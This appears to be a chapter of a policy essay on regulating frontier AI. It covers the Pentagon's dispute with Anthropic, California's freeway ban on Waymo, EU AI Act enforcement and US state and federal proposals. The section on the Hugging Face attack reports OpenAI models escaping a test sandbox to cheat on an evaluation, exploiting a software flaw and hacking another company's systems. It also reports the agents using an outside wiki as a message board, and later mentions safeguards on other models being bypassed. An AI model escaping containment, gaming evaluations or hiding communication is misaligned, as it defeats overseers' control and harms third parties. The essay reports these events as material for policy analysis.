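American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing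 surveillance law does not account for what AI makes possible.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar term compulsory in all the Pentagon's AI contracts. If he had stopped there, he would have been applying a general rule, under which any supplier could accept the term or lose the business. He had a serious reason, since he did not think a supplier should be able to veto military decisions.

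Hegseth went further at a meeting on 24 February, giving Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both too risky to use and essential to the government.

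Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. But the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth applied the supply-chain label under two laws. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts on 9 March, because Congress had given one court in Washington sole power to review decisions under the broader law.

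The San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had not heard its side first, and had acted arbitrarily. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo dated after two of the three measures. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but not that it could punish the one it rejected. She struck down one of the two labels, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

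On 25 September the Washington appeals court upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the broader law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its use, even without a bad motive. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about sabotage and deception. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

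Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label remains in force. Commercial talks have continued during the lawsuits, and Lin noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

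The dispute supports several of the objections to steering. Anthropic could not have predicted in July 2025 that restrictions the Pentagon had accepted would make it a security risk eight months later. The remedies worked only in part. Officials gave reasons, but mostly after they had acted. Courts reviewed the decisions, but the San Francisco court took almost six months to reach its final judgment. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the label it was reviewing while the case continued, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic says the labels have cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The two courts also reached opposite results on much the same facts, largely because one law defines the risk more broadly than the other, so how well judicial review protects a company depends on the criteria in the statute.

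A supporter of licensing can fairly reply that Hegseth was a customer, not a safety regulator, and that he objected to Anthropic's limits on its model rather than to a lack of them. An agency required to hear both sides and to act only on a narrow list of grounds would have had much less room to do what he did. But the legislature that creates such an agency cannot choose who will run it in ten years.

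Congress could also have settled the underlying question by law. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance*, an essay that applies Hayek's ideas to the dispute, argues that the state may prohibit dangerous uses of AI through general rules but should not order one company to abandon its safety judgments. A law on autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, so neither Hegseth nor Anthropic's managers would have to decide the matter by contract.

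### Waymo on California's freeways

California's dispute with Waymo, the driverless taxi company, is a more ordinary example of steering. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues and can restrict permits for driverless cars. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

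On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban covers both its testing and commercial permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo answered that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that there had been no collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo had now halted freeway rides in California twice in 2026 over safety, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

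Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If the same is true on freeways, and human drivers make the barred trips instead, the bar could cause more injuries than it prevents.

But an average over all roads can hide a particular fault. A car that rarely crashes on city streets may still be dangerous to a road crew that does not expect traffic, and a few incursions without a collision are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes per freeway mile would be more useful, but overall crash figures do not provide those rates. Without them, the DMV had to use its judgment. The term "imminent hazard" is also too vague for Waymo to have known in advance how many incursions would be too many.

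The DMV still used its discretion fairly carefully. It had tried milder measures first, it acted within a week of the Highway 101 incident, and it left Waymo free to drive on city streets, where the company gives more than half a million rides a week. It was less open about the bar, which it did not announce until 17 November. If the bar turns out to be a mistake, the DMV can lift it, though it will have caused some weeks of slower journeys and perhaps some additional crashes.

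An agency that had to rule on Heron would be in a harder position, because it would have no equivalent of Waymo's driving record and might not get the chance to correct a wrong approval.

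## European Union: general duties and powers over single models

The European Commission can make a developer take an AI model off the EU market, much as California's DMV took Waymo's cars off the freeways. The power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that mostly regulates particular uses of AI but has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Most of that chapter sets out general duties, and a developer doesn't need permission to release a model. But if officials are dissatisfied with how a company meets those duties, they can take a series of steps against it, each leaving more to their judgment than the last.

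The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission, which acts through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### Duties for all models and for the riskiest

*Article 53* of the act (European Commission, official online edition) gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. Calder, for example, must document how it trained and tested Heron, and give the authorities this documentation on request. It must tell businesses that build on Heron what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train Heron. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has "systemic risk".

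Systemic risks are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely through the products built on them. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, providers must test such models, including by deliberately attacking them, and assess and mitigate the risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". Because this is a standard rather than a fixed rule like California's 15-day deadline, a company may learn only afterwards whether it reported in time.

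Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Egret, Calder's smaller model, took 3.6 × 10^25. Article 52 gives Calder two weeks to notify the Commission after Egret crosses the threshold, or after Calder learns that it will. Calder can argue that Egret is an exception. The threshold works as a general rule for developers who accept it, but an official has to judge each request for an exception.

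### Designating a single model

Calder could stay below the threshold by training a small model on Heron's outputs. The act addresses such gaps by letting the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of its training compute. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls these "individual decisions" and bases them on an overall assessment. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, capabilities and users. The act doesn't fix how much each criterion counts.

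Designation is a mild form of case-by-case direction. An official picks the model, but the law has already fixed the duties that follow, and the model can stay on the market. However, Calder must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. By then, the model may be out of date.

The Commission can also amend the criteria, so it has a large part in writing the rules it applies when it designates models. The European Parliament and the member states can block such an amendment, which gives some protection against a criterion aimed at one company.

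### The Code of Practice

The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks gives Calder very little guidance on what to do with Heron. The voluntary Code of Practice provides more detail in its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under Article 53, companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard replaces it. Unlike the code, the standard would give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

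A company that stays outside the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. *Article 55* in an annotated edition of the act applies the same condition to the duties on systemic risk. Calder can therefore either follow commitments it can read in advance or use its own method, which an official will assess. This combines the two philosophies sensibly, since a company with a better method can still use it. But most companies will probably prefer the code, because an official's view of an unusual method is hard to predict.

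The code will change too. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Models change faster than that, but a known schedule is easier to plan for than sudden revisions.

### From questions to withdrawal

If the Commission becomes concerned about Heron, it can first request information from Calder under Article 91. The request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate Heron itself or through independent experts, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Calder must then provide access to the model, including its source code if necessary.

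Article 93 lets the Commission go further. It can request that Calder take measures to comply with the basic duties or to reduce a risk, and that it restrict, withdraw or recall Heron. Calder can be fined for refusing. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, whereas withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". It is odd that the milder measure has the stricter test, even though a court would probably also require withdrawal to be proportionate.

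Calder can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission may make them binding and close the case. This could fix a fault quickly, but the settlement would apply to one company, and competitors may not know whether they would get the same terms.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, while one with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side.

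| Step | Whom it concerns | What the official decides | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in Articles 53 and 55 | All providers in the class | Whether a company's method is adequate | Framework-setting |
| Presumption at 10^25 operations | All models above it | Only requests for an exception | Framework-setting |
| Designation | One model | Whether the further duties apply | A mixture |
| Information request | One provider | The questions and the deadline | Enforcing a general rule |
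| Evaluation | One model | The tests and who runs them | Enforcing a general rule |
| Risk reduction or binding commitments | One model | Much of the result | Outcome-steering |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | One model | The result | Outcome-steering |
| Fine | One provider | The amount, up to a limit | Enforcing a general rule |

Judged by the four questions, the act starts as framework-setting and can end as outcome-steering. Its duties apply to a class of models, but its strongest powers apply to a single model. Lawmakers fixed the wording in advance, though Calder may not know what adequate mitigation means for Heron until an official judges it. Officials have little discretion over the threshold but a lot over withdrawing a model. The act leaves the result to Calder until the Commission uses Article 93.

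EU courts have more power over fines than over withdrawals, though losing the EU market could easily cost Calder more than a €300 million fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If Calder challenges a withdrawal, judges can annul an unlawful decision but cannot replace it with their own. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends the procedural rights in EU product law to model providers, which normally gives them at least ten working days to respond.

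### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the first hard case 12 days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. To cheat on the evaluation they were taking, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked the systems on which Hugging Face runs its platform.

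Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament as a rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post". 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is fair as a criticism of the system, since a supervisor should not have to rely on a company's publicity to learn of an attack. But in July the AI Office could do little more than ask, because the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year with no penalty for ignoring it.

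It is also disputed whether the act covers an attack that begins inside a laboratory. *The EU’s AI rules face their first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026) raises the question, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts. The difficulty probably lies in the definition of a general-purpose model. The definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

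This exclusion would hardly help a company whose model was already on sale when it escaped. It might help with an unreleased model, such as the one in the third of Anthropic's incidents. The Commission could reply that Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from the development of models, so the drafters must have meant it to cover work in laboratories. A company could answer that this duty begins only once a model meets the definition. Both readings seem possible, and officials would have a firmer legal basis for acting if legislators settled the point.

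### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the regulator, thinks the office now expects providers to have their documents ready and to have either joined the code or met its three chapters in another way. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

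More than 30 providers received a request, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) adds that the copyright questions went especially to companies that had avoided voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content. This is consistent with enforcing a general rule, since the authority asked many companies about the same published duties and began with those it knew least about.

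The incidents soon led the Commission to focus on particular companies. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

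In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November the Commission had followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, which parts of the EU they had affected and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

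The Commission was therefore still gathering information four months after the attack on Hugging Face. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge it to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Officials can reasonably say that they need the facts first, but newer models appear while they gather them. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, along with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

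Staffing also limits what the Commission can do. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, or about one for each company that received a request in August. Only some of those companies have models with systemic risk, and the unit can hire outside experts, so it may manage a few thorough investigations, but it could not check every claim. The open letter points out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the capacity to verify their compute use and test results. Without that capacity, the Commission has to rely on Calder's own calculations even to tell whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold.

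### The omnibus amendment

The rules on models took effect on schedule, but those on high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and controlling critical infrastructure, were delayed. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text with the changes is dated 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

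Predictability is one of the main benefits claimed for framework-setting, which is why Eucken made constancy a principle. A company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money earlier than it had to, which a competitor avoided by betting on a delay. More companies may now bet that the next deadline will also be delayed, much as people in Kydland and Prescott's example build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them.

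The delay still had a good reason. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it explained that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems in applying the act. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. Enforcing the rules without working authorities would also have been unpredictable, because a company's treatment would have depended on its location. The delay applied to everyone rather than to one favoured company. Most of the avoidable damage came from settling it so late. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, and companies then spent about eight months unsure which date would apply.

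Besides changing dates, the omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026. The omnibus also amended Article 75 so that the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot that Calder builds on Heron. This gives Calder one supervisor instead of up to 27, but it reduces the decentralisation that Wörsdörfer had welcomed in the draft.

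Some of these systems also need an outside assessment before sale if their use is high-risk. The AI Office is responsible for the assessment but has to delegate the work to private bodies, which the provider pays. This is the closest the act comes to requiring a developer like Calder to hold a licence, and it covers a particular use of Heron rather than the model itself.

### Is EU digital law ordoliberal?

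Some legal scholars see an indirect ordoliberal influence on much of the EU's digital regulation. In their account, the EU first treated the internet as a market that law has to set up and protect, and this habit still influences which policies officials consider reasonable. The law sets general conditions, companies work out the details because they know their business best, and authorities supervise them. On this view, even the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, changed the EU's rhetoric more than its method.

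The AI Act partly fits this description. Developers assess their own models, the code spells out broad duties, and private bodies write the technical standards. Leaving the details to industry is a kind of framework-setting, but it isn't obviously ordoliberal, because the founders of the Freiburg School strongly distrusted rules that companies write for themselves.

The act's long lists of banned practices, high-risk uses and required documents do not by themselves show that it steers outcomes, though critics of the ordoliberal label can point to them. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, counts nine prohibited practices. One is scoring citizens by their behaviour, and an ordoliberal could support that ban because it applies to everyone. The cost of producing so many documents is a better objection to the label, because it works against open markets.

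The Commission's discretion is harder to reconcile with ordoliberalism. Unlike Eucken's independent monopoly office, the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and is seeking an international agreement on AI with the United States. An official considering withdrawing an American model will know that the decision could affect those talks. Even if the official ignores the talks, the company may suspect that they influenced the decision. An independent agency with a published test for withdrawal would be closer to Eucken's ideas and make the power easier to defend when it is first used.

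The act draws more obviously on product-safety law than on ordoliberalism. Market surveillance, outside assessment bodies, withdrawal and recall all come from the rules for goods such as toys and machinery. This explains why the Commission has such strong powers over a product once it is on sale. It also helps explain the uncertainty over Hugging Face, because such goods rarely harm outsiders before they leave the factory.

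## United States: state laws, federal bills and executive decisions

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed general rules for the companies that train them, and members of Congress have proposed more. The Trump administration has dealt with particular models through letters, requests and an unpublished testing arrangement. One letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026, although no American law requires a licence to release a model.

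### The laws of California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026.

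The final version copies much of California's law, including its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. In both states a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the remaining differences:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
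| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can add reporting duties | The legislature | The new office, by regulation |

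These penalties are small. The New York bill originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. If Calder has $10 billion in yearly sales, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of its revenue, while the EU could fine it up to 3% of revenue. California's penalty clause also covers only large developers, according to the text in AGORA. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report a critical incident, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

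Both laws mainly set general rules. They apply to every developer above a published threshold, fix most duties in advance, and give no official the power to stop a model. Earlier Californian proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some models, but the legislature left both out, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. California's attorney general can sue Calder for breaking its own framework but can't replace that framework with a stricter one. New York's office has more discretion because it can write new reporting rules, though these would still apply to a class of companies.

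The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute, but it helps less in choosing between mandatory transparency and licensing, since a licensing official can also adapt to each new model.

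### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have required safety frameworks and audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned its provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

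The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. A developer that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past 36 months must publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

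The upper two tiers cover only developers that cross both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that sells nothing would fall outside them however much it spent. This gap is strange, because a company that keeps a powerful model for its own research may be among the most dangerous.

In other respects the bill fixes weaknesses in the state laws. A loss of control would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt, so the escape of OpenAI's agents in July would probably have qualified. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon, so it could cover a criminal who uses Heron to attack a bank. California's definition apparently does not cover that case.

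The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let the responsible official raise the thresholds but not lower them. A change would apply only to later duties, after at least 180 days' notice. Officials therefore couldn't lower the compute threshold to cover Egret after Calder had trained it, but if small models became dangerous, they would have to wait for Congress to act.

The private verifiers resemble the competing regulators that Hadfield proposes. They would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Heron's expected benefits are $3 billion. If one verifier thinks Heron has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion and Heron passes. If another puts the chance at 5%, the expected harm is $5 billion and Heron fails. Calder could therefore gain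 a lot by choosing the more optimistic verifier.

The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients' models turn out to be unsafe. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. A verifier that misjudged Heron would therefore mainly risk losing future business.

### Suspending a model under the bill

The FRONTIER Act would move from general rules to case-by-case direction if the Commerce secretary found that a particular model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that reached the same conclusion would have 72 hours to refer the model to the secretary.

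The secretary would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Calder would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Calder could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Breaking an order could cost Calder $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison.

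These limits answer many of the usual objections to discretion, but two problems remain. The first is that the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. Under a literal reading, almost any model with dangerous abilities already poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A court would probably interpret "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress could avoid the doubt by requiring evidence that serious harm is likely within a stated period.

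The other problem is that a court could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the secretary had issued a final one. The secretary, or someone the secretary chose, would hold the hearing. Calder could lose 45 days of sales without an independent judge examining the evidence. A short delay before court review is reasonable in an emergency, but one week would be easier to defend than 45 days.

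### Other proposals in Congress

Senate negotiators have discussed a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

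The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Who runs them matters because a court hearing Calder's challenge would get most of its evidence from these tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

The bill to ban superintelligent AI would leave less to official judgment, at least in its main prohibition. Officials would have to decide whether a system was superintelligent, but not whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

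| Proposal in 2026 | Stage reached | General rule | What officials would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Discussion draft | Safety frameworks and audits | Mainly whether a company has met its duties |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Introduced in the House | The same, plus private verifiers and incident reports | Who can be a verifier, and whether to suspend a model |
| Senate talks (September) | Under negotiation | Duty of care | Whether to block a release |
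| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Introduced | Prohibition of superintelligent AI | Whether a system falls within the prohibition |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when its unfinished bills will lapse. The sponsors may have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

### Should federal law override the states?

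Pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, has caused as much argument as the safety duties. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to set these laws aside.

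The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued for pre-emption in its assessment of a frontier AI framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that overrides state rules. Londono argues that a patchwork of state laws has proved costly, confusing and self-defeating for other digital technologies in the United States.

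The argument is sound for small companies, which can't afford a lawyer for every state. It is weaker for frontier safety laws. California and New York use the same thresholds and require nearly the same documents, and Calder could meet both reporting deadlines by sending its report within 72 hours. California's emergency office may also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. Compliance would cost more if many more states passed conflicting laws.

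Hayek's preference for trial and error supports leaving the states some room to legislate. New York could learn from California's first year that 15 days is too long, for example, or that the definition of an incident is too narrow. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the June draft would turn the current minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

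By that test, the FRONTIER Act does fairly well. Its audits and incident reports go further than the Californian duties they would replace. Its pre-emption is also narrower than the draft's, covering only transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This helped win over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft (Capitol Releases published its endorsement). But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. The bill also drops the draft's three-year limit on pre-emption. Restoring it would make Congress reconsider the federal rules before they were badly out of date.

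### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. Defense One (2026) reports that the order barred agencies from requiring a licence or approval for AI products. The Commerce Department required a licence for two AI products ten days later.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

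The government was seriously worried because another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared Chinese or Russian military intelligence would do the same. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July made concern about Mythos 5's hacking ability look more reasonable, although they involved a different danger.

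It is less clear that the evidence justified a shutdown. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked the models only what ordinary defenders would ask. R Street, which favours free markets, adds that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching. If the findings were that ordinary, the order took a defensive tool away from American hospitals and banks for very little gain.

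The legal basis was also uncertain. American export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, which usually means handing over something like source code. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that foreigners could copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though an expert might work out the source code from it. By contrast, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

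On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada had sued over the order only a week before it ended.

This decision was outcome-steering by the four questions. An official named one company and two models, acted after their release, relied on no published safety standard, and largely determined the result. The same administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether safety was the only motive. Even if the decision was right, a published standard would have made it easier to defend.

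The FRONTIER Act would have improved the procedure, but perhaps less than its sponsors hope. The secretary would have had to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and an order lasting 18 days could have stayed provisional throughout. Congress would have received a copy within three days, but the public might never have seen the reasons for the order.

### Voluntary testing under secret terms

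The executive order also created the government's main procedure for testing models before release. It lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days in advance, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The National Security Agency designs the test that determines which models qualify. The testing process and threshold are classified, and developers learn the threshold only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

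On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The companies agreed to take part, but the administration did not plan to publish the terms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public therefore does not know which "trusted partners" get early access to the strongest models.

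Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test could show attackers which abilities matter, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who has to take the test, how long it lasts, what happens after a bad result and how a company can object.

The arrangement is formally voluntary, and no statute punishes a company that stays out. The Next Web argues that the preview period and secret thresholds still work as a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. The gate's strength depends on how officials treat a company that refuses, and the June order gave developers reason to worry about that. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* warns that a president can easily revise the order's ban on compulsory approval.

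### Licences for chips

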